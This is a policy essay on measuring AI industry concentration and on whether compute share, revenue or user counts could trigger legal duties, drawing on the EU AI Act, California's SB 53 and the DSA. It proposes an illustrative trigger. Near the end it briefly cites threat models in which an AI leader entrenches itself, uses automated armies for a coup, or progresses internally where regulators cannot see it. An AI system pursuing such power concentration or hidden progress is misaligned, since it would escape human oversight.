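Sales and user numbers don't measure what a company builds and keeps for itself. OpenAI divided its computing capacity in 2025 roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development, according to Epoch AI. The research half was equivalent to about 870,000 H100s, more than SpaceXAI's entire capacity, and produced no revenue or users that year.

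Suppose the company with the most revenue builds a much better model and uses it only for its own research. Its sales would stay the same, or fall if it ran the new model on chips that had been serving customers. Its market share would then shrink, and the HHI would probably fall too, even as its lead grew. Someone who fears that AI will speed up AI research would regard this as the most dangerous case, yet a rule based on revenue or users would become less likely to trigger.

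Computing capacity is the best available measure here because it includes internal use, but it doesn't show whether a company's chips are being used to serve customers or to train a new model. Public capability scores begin only when outsiders can test a model. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners two weeks before its public release in October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and a company could keep a model private for much longer.

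### The distance behind the leader

Another way to describe the industry is by how long other developers take to match the best model. This lag is a length of time rather than a market share, so it can't be squared and summed into an HHI. Measuring it doesn't require defining a market, but the result depends on the test used to compare models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models with a general index of AI benchmarks. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached 337 points 93 days earlier. This gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day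 every day until a better open-weight model appears, when it will shrink suddenly. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be longer.

In cybersecurity, the gap in October was six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. Closed models had scored 157 in March and 162 in April, and the leaders had since reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly older open models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

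The choice of test can double the measured gap, even on general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can deliberately prepare for a public test, or its questions can end up in their training data, so the private figure is probably more reliable. An authority that published its test in advance, as a predictable rule would require, might therefore underestimate the gap.

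The gap between the leading companies is smaller. In mid-October Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score of 169 on Epoch's general index, and Google had 166. On 9 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of 8 points, or four months, in the first months of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic's new 5-point lead equalled about ten weeks.

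A short gap limits what a leader can charge, since customers willing to wait or use a slightly worse model can go elsewhere. But it doesn't make the industry safe or the leader harmless. In Epoch's experiments, GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, even though it was months behind. If AI progress speeds up, a constant three-month gap will mean a growing difference in ability.

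### How quickly the order changes

Revenue shares have changed the fastest. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* gives annualised revenue for mid-2025, and Voronoi gives Epoch's figures for early 2026.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's share of the two | HHI of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025, annualised | $13 billion | $5 billion | 72% | 5,988 |
| Early 2026, annualised | $24 billion | $19 billion | 56% | 5,068 |
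| Third quarter of 2026, actual | $10 billion | $17 billion | 37% | 5,336 |

OpenAI lost half of its share in little more than a year, but the HHI stayed close to the two-firm minimum of 5,000. The index doesn't show a change of leader, because it gives the same value whichever firm has which share. Epoch AI (2026) puts the companies' combined annualised revenue at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 and $105 billion in August 2026, so a dollar threshold that looked high in 2024 would have been very low two years later. OpenAI may be recovering, since its revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

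Ownership of chips changes much more slowly, because building data centres takes years and a great deal of money. The five largest American owners' combined share rose only 8 percentage points in almost two years. Use of the chips changes at a speed in between. OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, faster than total world capacity.

Epoch AI gives a deliberately simple illustration of how concentrated AI computing could become. If OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and grow a third faster each year than the total, they will use about 80 percent within five years. If the two companies had equal shares, their contribution to the HHI would rise from 200 points to 3,200. It would reach 1,800 after just under four years, when each had 30 percent. Growth that fast may not last, because chip production would have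 to keep up.

These speeds are a problem for rules like the one in the Digital Markets Act, which presumes that a position is durable after three years above a threshold. In mid-2025 Anthropic had 28 percent of the two companies' revenue, and less of the whole market. If a rule required a share of at least 30 percent in three consecutive calendar years, the first year Anthropic could qualify would be 2026, so the rule could not apply to it before the end of 2028, when it might no longer be in the lead.

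## AI duties that already start at a number

Calculating an AI developer's market share requires data from its rivals, which is a large part of why the estimates above are so rough. Governments that have already tied some AI duties to numbers avoided this problem by choosing quantities a company can count on its own: the computation used to train a model, the company's revenue, or its users.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU Digital Services Act |
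|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | A model's training compute | A model's training compute; the developer's revenue | Monthly EU users of a platform or search engine |
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; more than $500 million a year | 45 million |
| Consequence | Duties to notify, test the model and reduce its risks | Duties to publish safety information and report incidents | Designation, with risk assessments and audits |
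| Way out | Argument that the model poses no systemic risk | No rebuttal | Loss of users |
| Who measures and decides | Provider measures and notifies; the Commission can reject its arguments | Developer measures; the state can sue | Company reports; the Commission designates |

### The EU's presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Under Article 51, a model with "high-impact capabilities" counts as having systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. The total includes the main training run, fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data.

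The provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. Releasing the model openly doesn't remove these duties. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

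A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, companies allocate computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a 30 percent margin of error in compute estimates, so a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could actually be above the threshold.

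When a provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Digital Markets Act has similar wording, but most rebuttals under it succeeded. Unlike that Act, the AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission to decide. It also classifies models above the threshold automatically, without a designation decision, unless the Commission accepts the provider's arguments.

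The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this, including the model's size, training data, test results, number of registered end users and reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. The gatekeeper test uses the same number of business users, but here it settles only one of the seven criteria.

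Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company that builds a powerful model and uses it only for its own research may therefore escape most of the duties, although the model's computing total would be the same if it were put on the market.

### What has happened since the duties began

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk AI systems. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no changes to Articles 51 and 52 or to Annex XIII. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

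Three weeks later the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports these questions and an open letter in which three civil society groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to develop the capacity to check providers' claims about computing.

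That objection is stronger here than for merger filings. A deal's price appears in a contract that two parties with opposed interests have signed, but only the developer and perhaps its cloud supplier know how long a training run lasted and how many chips it used.

The requests imply that the AI Office already treats some models as having systemic risk, but they don't show how often the threshold misclassifies models. The gatekeeper test is easier to evaluate because the Commission announced its designations and the rebuttals it accepted for each service. The AI Act requires a public list of models with systemic risk, and if that list also included successful rebuttals, readers could evaluate the threshold in a similar way.

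### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The company must publish a report on each new model of this size. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

The company has further duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, so SB 53 covers some activity that the AI Act may miss.

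The revenue test exempts small developers from the heavier duties, but it also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing. An alternative threshold based on market value, like the one in the gatekeeper test, would reduce this problem.

Penalties under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum rate is 3 percent, which would be about $1 billion on the roughly $33 billion Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026.

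New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law. The version legislators first passed covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. The final version uses a $500 million revenue threshold instead and keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. These duties are scheduled to begin on 1 January 2027.

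Federal preemption, in which national law displaces state law, is the main threat to both statutes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and asked for proposed federal legislation to override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so whether the states' thresholds survive depends on Congress and the courts.

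President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a federal threshold, requiring companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Is training compute still a good proxy?

One objection to these thresholds is that they become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the EU's figure reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would pass it in the coming months. When legislators chose 10²⁵, very few models were that large. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a fixed number becomes a worse test for them as the leading models improve. A model just above the threshold may now be far behind the leading ones.

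France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebuttal. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but in April the Commission had still not committed to a change.

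A higher threshold would leave out models that have fallen behind, but it would also miss more models with dangerous abilities, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. After three years, a model with that ability needs only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a ninth of the EU's threshold. No single threshold can account for both the leaders' growing budgets, which are a reason to raise it, and the decline in computing needed for a given ability, which is a reason to lower it.

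Sara Hooker made a broader version of this criticism in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Small models can outperform much larger ones when trained on better data. A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, without adding to its training compute.

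Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the measure in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Compute is easy to quantify, and a company can estimate it before training starts. It is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts most small developers. Test scores are closer to what regulators care about, but they are available only after training, and developers can prepare for published tests, as the difference between public and private benchmarks suggested.

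The defence is persuasive where crossing the line leads to testing and reporting, because the provider of a harmless model above the threshold then has some extra work but can keep selling it. The threshold offers little protection against a dangerous model below it. The EU can use Annex XIII to cover such a model, but only if officials notice it, and SB 53 has no equivalent power. Detailing the Annex XIII criteria was among the low-priority tasks in the Commission's note.

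### How ChatGPT became a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, an EU law about illegal content and other harms online. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service in the law's strictest tier. That tier starts at an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has to publish its user count every six months, and the count includes only people who use ChatGPT's search feature.

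| Six months to | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The March 2025 figure, reported by Search Engine Land, was just under the threshold and nearly four times the previous one. At that growth rate, the number of users in a single month had probably passed 45 million before the end of March. OpenAI first reported an average above the threshold on 22 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The Commission designated the service just over ten months later, using the 159.1 million figure. By then, OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page listed the fourth figure in the table, which is more than four times the threshold. The additional duties apply from January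 2027.

The number was well above 45 million throughout those ten months, but it was unclear what kind of service ChatGPT is. The Commission was still assessing that question in April 2026, when OpenAI published the 159 million figure (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). The law has two categories, search engines and platforms that spread other people's content to the public, and legislators wrote both before ChatGPT existed. Classification caused delay here, as market definition does in merger cases.

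The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers questions partly by searching the web. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that calling it a platform would have implied that a model's answers are third-party material, for which platforms have some protection from liability. But the choice left a dispute about which uses of ChatGPT the new duties cover. They should apply when someone asks it to name the candidates in a local election, but may not when the same person goes on to discuss whom to vote for.

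Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read the decision more broadly. The decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function. This reading seems more practical, since the same model writes the answer whether or not it runs a search first. The Commission has not yet shown how broadly it will apply the duties. If they cover ordinary conversation, they will protect many people who were left out of the user count that triggered them.

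The Commission initially relies on companies' own user counts. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission publishes these figures without endorsing the companies' methods. A service can leave the tier if its user count falls. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult video site, in May 2025, and the site's extra duties stopped four months later.

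### A list of companies instead of a number

The accord that President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 has no measured quantity or threshold, because its commitments are voluntary and apply to the companies that signed. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

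A list can be written quickly, without arguing over how to count FLOP. It can also include a company such as Nvidia, whose importance comes from selling chips. But a new developer that overtook all six would have no obligations until it chose to sign, while a signatory that fell far behind would still have its commitments. The accord therefore can't bind anyone to a response to future events, which is the purpose of a trigger. How long it lasts depends on whether the companies are willing to continue and how interested the administration is in holding them to it.

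### Size without shares

None of the thresholds in these laws compares a company with its competitors. If ten equally matched developers each train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that all ten models have high-impact capabilities. It makes no such presumption about a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even if one developer supplies the entire market with it.

User thresholds also apply regardless of market share. When ChatGPT was designated, Google Search had declared 364 million monthly EU users and Microsoft's Bing 119 million, so ChatGPT had about a quarter of the three services' total. That share played no part in the decision. The game platform Roblox entered the strictest tier on the same day with 46.6 million users.

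This suits these laws' purposes. A model that helps someone attack a power station is dangerous no matter how many rivals its developer has, and a service with a small market share can still spread false information to 45 million people.

The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model's abilities with those of the most advanced models, but several developers can match the leader at once. Even the presumption about reach in Annex XIII counts the businesses that have access to a model, not how many of them could switch to another.

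## Whether an AI concentration measure could trigger obligations

The AI laws in force depend on the size of a model, a company or its user base, and most proposed laws also use size. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should apply to large developers instead of individual models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending would bring in a well-funded newcomer before it had trained anything.

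Part of their case is that training compute has become a poor guide to ability. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Compute rules are also unclear when a regulated model helps to discover a more efficient design and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. The law would have to specify whether the new model is regulated too. A threshold based on a company's total spending avoids that question, and it also covers risks that don't come from any one model, such as the theft of an important algorithm.

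The $1 billion threshold separates frontier developers from start-ups but does not distinguish among frontier developers. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and about half of its capacity went to research and development.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes a similar test. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP if they also have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending criterion would cover well-funded laboratories with no sales, which California's revenue test misses. The consequences would include independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models. Penalties would depend on worldwide revenue. An earlier Anthropic document, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested a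 lower revenue threshold of about $100 million.

### Proposals based on ability or competition

Karnofsky (2024) describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer must have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, delaying the model if necessary. These precommitments depend on what a model can do, not on its developer's position in the industry. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that people can agree on such a commitment even if they disagree about how soon the danger will arrive.

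Most of these commitments were voluntary in 2024, and they have not held well. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, claims that each of the three leading developers has since walked back or worked around its own safety commitments. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI models have already done, or nearly done, the things that people in 2020 might have named as reasons to pause. That is weaker evidence, because it is easy to write a 2020 commitment with hindsight. But both complaints suggest that a trigger needs legal force and a condition written down beforehand.

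Economists have paid more attention to concentration itself. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a model costs a lot but serving another customer costs little, so a company's average cost falls as it grows. They suggest regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with rules on prices, quality and equal access, and breaking them up only as a last resort. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* discusses stronger separation, such as keeping cloud companies out of the market for models.

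None of these proposals gives a market share, HHI or capability lead at which duties would begin, and nobody seems to have published a fully specified trigger of that kind.

The merger threshold of 1,800 would be a poor substitute, because published estimates of the HHI for AI differ by more than a factor of ten. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gets about 360 for AI models by counting business relationships, but says that using revenue would probably give a higher figure. *Artificial Intelligence* gets about 490 for the organisations that produce frontier models, but 5,539 when it groups them by country. The country figure uses only 23 models from a partial year. In all of 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones 68, which gives a little over 4,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts language-model services at 2,086 in early 2026, down from 4,558 three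 years earlier. It calls that "moderately concentrated", using the 2010 threshold of 2,500, but under the current American guidelines it would be highly concentrated.

An HHI also measures the concentration of a whole market, so a law based on it would need another rule to decide which companies have the duties. A threshold for each company's own share would not need that extra rule.

### An illustrative trigger

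The trigger below is only an illustration. It uses computing capacity because, unlike revenue and user counts, capacity covers work a company keeps to itself.

| Part | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of the world's operating AI computing capacity that a developer uses, whether it owns or rents the chips |
| Threshold | 10 percent |
| Waiting time | None for the first stage; another reading above 10 percent six months later for the second |
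| Consequence | First stage: disclosure. Second stage: independent audits and closer review of large deals |
| Way out | Evidence that the share overstates the developer's position, or two readings below 10 percent |
| Who measures and decides | Developers and cloud companies report; a public body publishes the world total and designates developers |

No study supports a threshold of 10 percent. The largest developers were close to that level at the end of 2025, so using it shows how sensitive such a rule would be.

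The public body could publish the number of H100-equivalents that equals 10 percent of the world total. Each developer could then compare its own capacity with that number without needing its rivals' data. At the end of 2025, the number would have been about 1.6 million.

The world total depends on whether it includes chips once they are sold or only once they are operating. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by that date, but Epoch AI estimates that only 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The table divides each developer's estimated use by each of these three totals.

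| Developer | Share of 20 million | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8.7% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 7.9% | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Anthropic | 6.0% | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 5.0% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 3.1% | 3.8% | 5.1% |

With the middle total, the first stage would have applied only to OpenAI on 31 December 2025, and DeepMind would have fallen 17,000 H100-equivalents short of the threshold. If the total included every chip sold, no developer would have reached the threshold. With the longer delay, DeepMind would have reached it too. The estimates of each developer's use are also uncertain. With the middle total, the 90 percent range for OpenAI's share is 7.8 to 13.7 percent. Mandatory reports would narrow that range, but the law would first have to define which chips count as operating.

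The trigger would probably not have applied to anyone a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, or about 6 percent of all those sold by then.

The second stage requires an estimate for June 2026. If OpenAI's capacity was quadrupling each year while the world total tripled, as Epoch AI expected, its share would have reached about 12.6 percent on 30 June. If the law then allowed two months to report, 45 working days to designate and six months to comply, as the Digital Markets Act does, the heavier duties would bind in early May 2027, 16 months after the first reading. OpenAI's capacity would have grown more than sixfold over those 16 months if it kept quadrupling each year.

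The trigger might not have applied to Anthropic, even though Anthropic had higher revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 and the best public model in November. To meet the threshold, Anthropic would have needed about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in June, 2.3 times what it used in December. A high share of computing capacity therefore doesn't reliably identify the developer with the most capable model or the most customers.

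Other measures would have covered different companies. A 10 percent threshold for owning chips would have covered Google, Meta and at least one of Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A rule triggered by a three-month capability lead over every other developer would have applied to no one in November, when Anthropic led by about ten weeks.

### Three possible consequences

A rough measure like this one is suited to triggering disclosure because a mistake would only create some unnecessary paperwork. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report at regular intervals whether they have found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model they are training, storing or using. This avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Several laws already require safety reports above a size threshold, so a concentration trigger would add most by requiring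 information about a developer's position, such as its long-term chip contracts and how much capacity it uses for its own research.

A reversed burden of proof has to apply to a specific decision. In American merger law, that decision is whether a court should block a particular deal. A developer above the threshold could have to show that an acquisition, a licence-and-hire deal or an exclusive contract for chips would leave its rivals with enough capacity. This rule would require nothing of the developer until it proposed such a deal, but it would do little to limit a developer that grew by building its own capacity. Applying the rule by mistake could also end a deal that should have gone ahead, since some deals can't survive a long review.

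Standing duties range from independent audits to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power plants. Audits are easier to justify than duties to give customers or competitors access. The case for access duties, as Vipra and Korinek explain it, is that a developer can withdraw its model from businesses that have built products on it, and has a reason to do so if it starts competing with them. The danger is greatest when those businesses have no other model to switch to, so market concentration matters more for access duties than for safety testing.

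The illustrative trigger could justify disclosure and perhaps audits, but not access duties. A 10 percent share of computing capacity is not enough to show that customers would struggle to switch developers. Others hold the remaining 90 percent, and in December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. An access rule would need evidence about customers, such as a developer's share of business spending and the cost of switching. It would also need exceptions for dangerous capabilities, because forced sharing could help people who want to misuse them.

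### Growth without mergers

Merger rules would not cover most of the leading developers' growth, which has come from building and renting computing capacity. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

A threshold based on a company's current share avoids this objection because it applies however the company grew. But most of the economic models give less support to limiting the level of concentration than to limiting the change a merger causes.

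A legislature could instead require a filing for very large computing contracts, such as Anthropic's rental of a SpaceX data centre. Officials would then learn of a change before or soon after it happened, which is part of what makes merger review work. The requirement wouldn't cover data centres that Google or Meta build for their own laboratories.

### What a share can say about power

Economists have tested concentration thresholds against prices, but not against political influence or how hard that influence is to reverse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several ways that a leader in AI could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance. It might buy up rare minerals or good sites for power stations before others recognised their value. Automated armies could also make a coup easier. A company's share of computing power may be some indication of its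 ability to buy up such resources, but control of an army depends much more on governments and contracts.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that concentration alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment. A case for that conclusion must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correcting it fail. That seems right, and an HHI can't explain either because it measures only market concentration.

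Officials could still use a share to decide whom to examine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure. That compromise is acceptable for disclosure, which would produce some of the missing evidence. It is much less acceptable for a break-up, because a legislature would be imposing a nearly irreversible remedy based on an untested number.

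Better data may not solve every problem with a concentration trigger. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, but says that nobody knows how to measure whether a system can drive catastrophically dangerous AI development by itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a company might make rapid progress internally without the growth in hardware that would reveal it. If a developer found a way to do three times as much research with the same chips, its share of computing power would stay the same.

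### Moving activity out of the count

Companies already price mergers just below the filing threshold, so developers will probably look for similar ways to stay below an AI trigger. Narrow accounting rules would help them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that counting only a complete training run, and not repeated computations or abandoned versions, would let developers omit large parts of their work. The illustrative trigger avoids that particular problem by counting the chips a developer uses, whatever it uses them for.

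A developer could instead divide its chips among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to look through such arrangements. Banking regulators, for example, treat companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

That reply works for subsidiaries, but less well for independent partners. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI calls it debatable whether such capacity belongs in the developer's total. Including it might raise OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures by around a quarter each. If the world total were 12 million, Anthropic's share would rise from 9.9 percent to about 12.4 percent. The law would have to specify in advance whether to count this capacity, since either choice gives companies a reason to rearrange their contracts.

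Cloud bills are a useful check on self-reported chip use, because when OpenAI rents chips, its supplier has a separate record of the transaction. Self-reporting would be least reliable for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, which mostly use their parent companies' chips and so have few transactions that an outside supplier could confirm.

### A brief lead or a lasting one

A long waiting time lets a leader become entrenched, while a short one may burden a company whose lead is about to disappear. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* finds that the number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight over three years, and that developers stay in this group for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by almost 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. The OECD still expects risks to competition to grow, because chips, cloud services and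 data remain concentrated and a leader's models may help it build better ones. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* also warns that waiting too long could entrench large technology companies.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these views. On some measures of ability, heavy spending buys only a temporary advantage, and the leader's gap over a developer with a fixed budget grows at first, then shrinks as hardware and methods improve for both. On other measures, performance has no upper limit and the gap can last. A waiting time works well for temporary leads because it excludes companies that others will soon catch. But it wrongly protects a company whose early lead compounds, or one that can use a few months of superiority to secure a permanent advantage.

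Nobody can reliably tell in advance which kind of lead a company has, so it is sensible to make the waiting time depend on the consequence, as the illustrative trigger does. Obligations close to utility regulation could require a longer period and direct evidence that customers can't switch.

The same analysis shows that any concentration trigger could miss the risk when many developers eventually reach a dangerous capability, because each one's share may fall as the capability spreads. Covering that case would require capability thresholds, or size thresholds low enough to include those developers.

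### Whether fewer developers would be safer

Competition law treats concentration as likely to be harmful, but some people who worry about AI safety see advantages in having fewer developers. Vipra and Korinek set out both positions. On the second view, rivals may neglect safety research and release models too early in order to keep up with one another. A few companies are also easier to monitor than many, and a responsible leader without close rivals could slow down.

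On the other hand, a company with monopoly profits can spend more on building powerful models. It may also use its buying power to get chips and talent on better terms, and its influence to weaken the rules that apply to it. If most of the economy depends on one model, a flaw in that model can affect many industries at once.

The case for a responsible monopolist depends heavily on who the monopolist is. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek pointed to developers' public statements about putting safety first, but noted that the profit motive might undermine them. If ARI's account of weakened commitments is accurate, relying on those statements looks unwise. The monitoring argument is stronger, but it requires officials with the power to inspect and enough independence to act on what they find. Without effective supervision, concentration would lose most of its safety advantage.

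A trigger doesn't have to settle this dispute if its consequences don't change the number of developers. People who want one careful leader should want outsiders to check that it is careful, and people who fear concentrated power have an even clearer reason to want that information. The two groups would disagree about break-ups and compulsory sharing, which is another reason to keep those remedies out of an automatic rule.

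The trigger could still discourage cooperation that both sides want. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from joint safety research. A rule that added together the capacity of cooperating companies would deter them further. The law could state that sharing safety tests or warnings about dangerous behaviour doesn't make two developers count as one company under the threshold.

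### Developers abroad

A country can impose duties on foreign companies that sell there, as the EU did when it designated ByteDance. It has much less power over a company that builds a model abroad and uses it internally. The Closing Window adds that AI chips are spreading to smaller countries and that researchers are getting better at training models across separate locations. Both trends would make it harder for one government to calculate the world total.

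The illustrative trigger would also miss China almost entirely. Epoch AI puts all Chinese companies together at about 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent overseas. Unless those omissions are very large, no single Chinese developer could have reached 10 percent, even though several build models nearly as good as the best.

Lowering the threshold to 2 or 3 percent might include some of them, but it would turn a test of concentration into an ordinary test of size. Governments could instead exchange readings and recognise each other's audits. This would work only between willing governments, and it wouldn't compel a foreign developer that doesn't need their customers. A domestic rule is still useful in a country where most of the relevant companies are based, which for now is the United States.

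### Which antitrust features carry over

ICLE has argued against mechanically applying rules written for large technology platforms to AI, and says AI assistants and agents need an approach that fits their context. That is a good reason not to use the HHI values for AI, though some of the procedures around them are easier to reuse.

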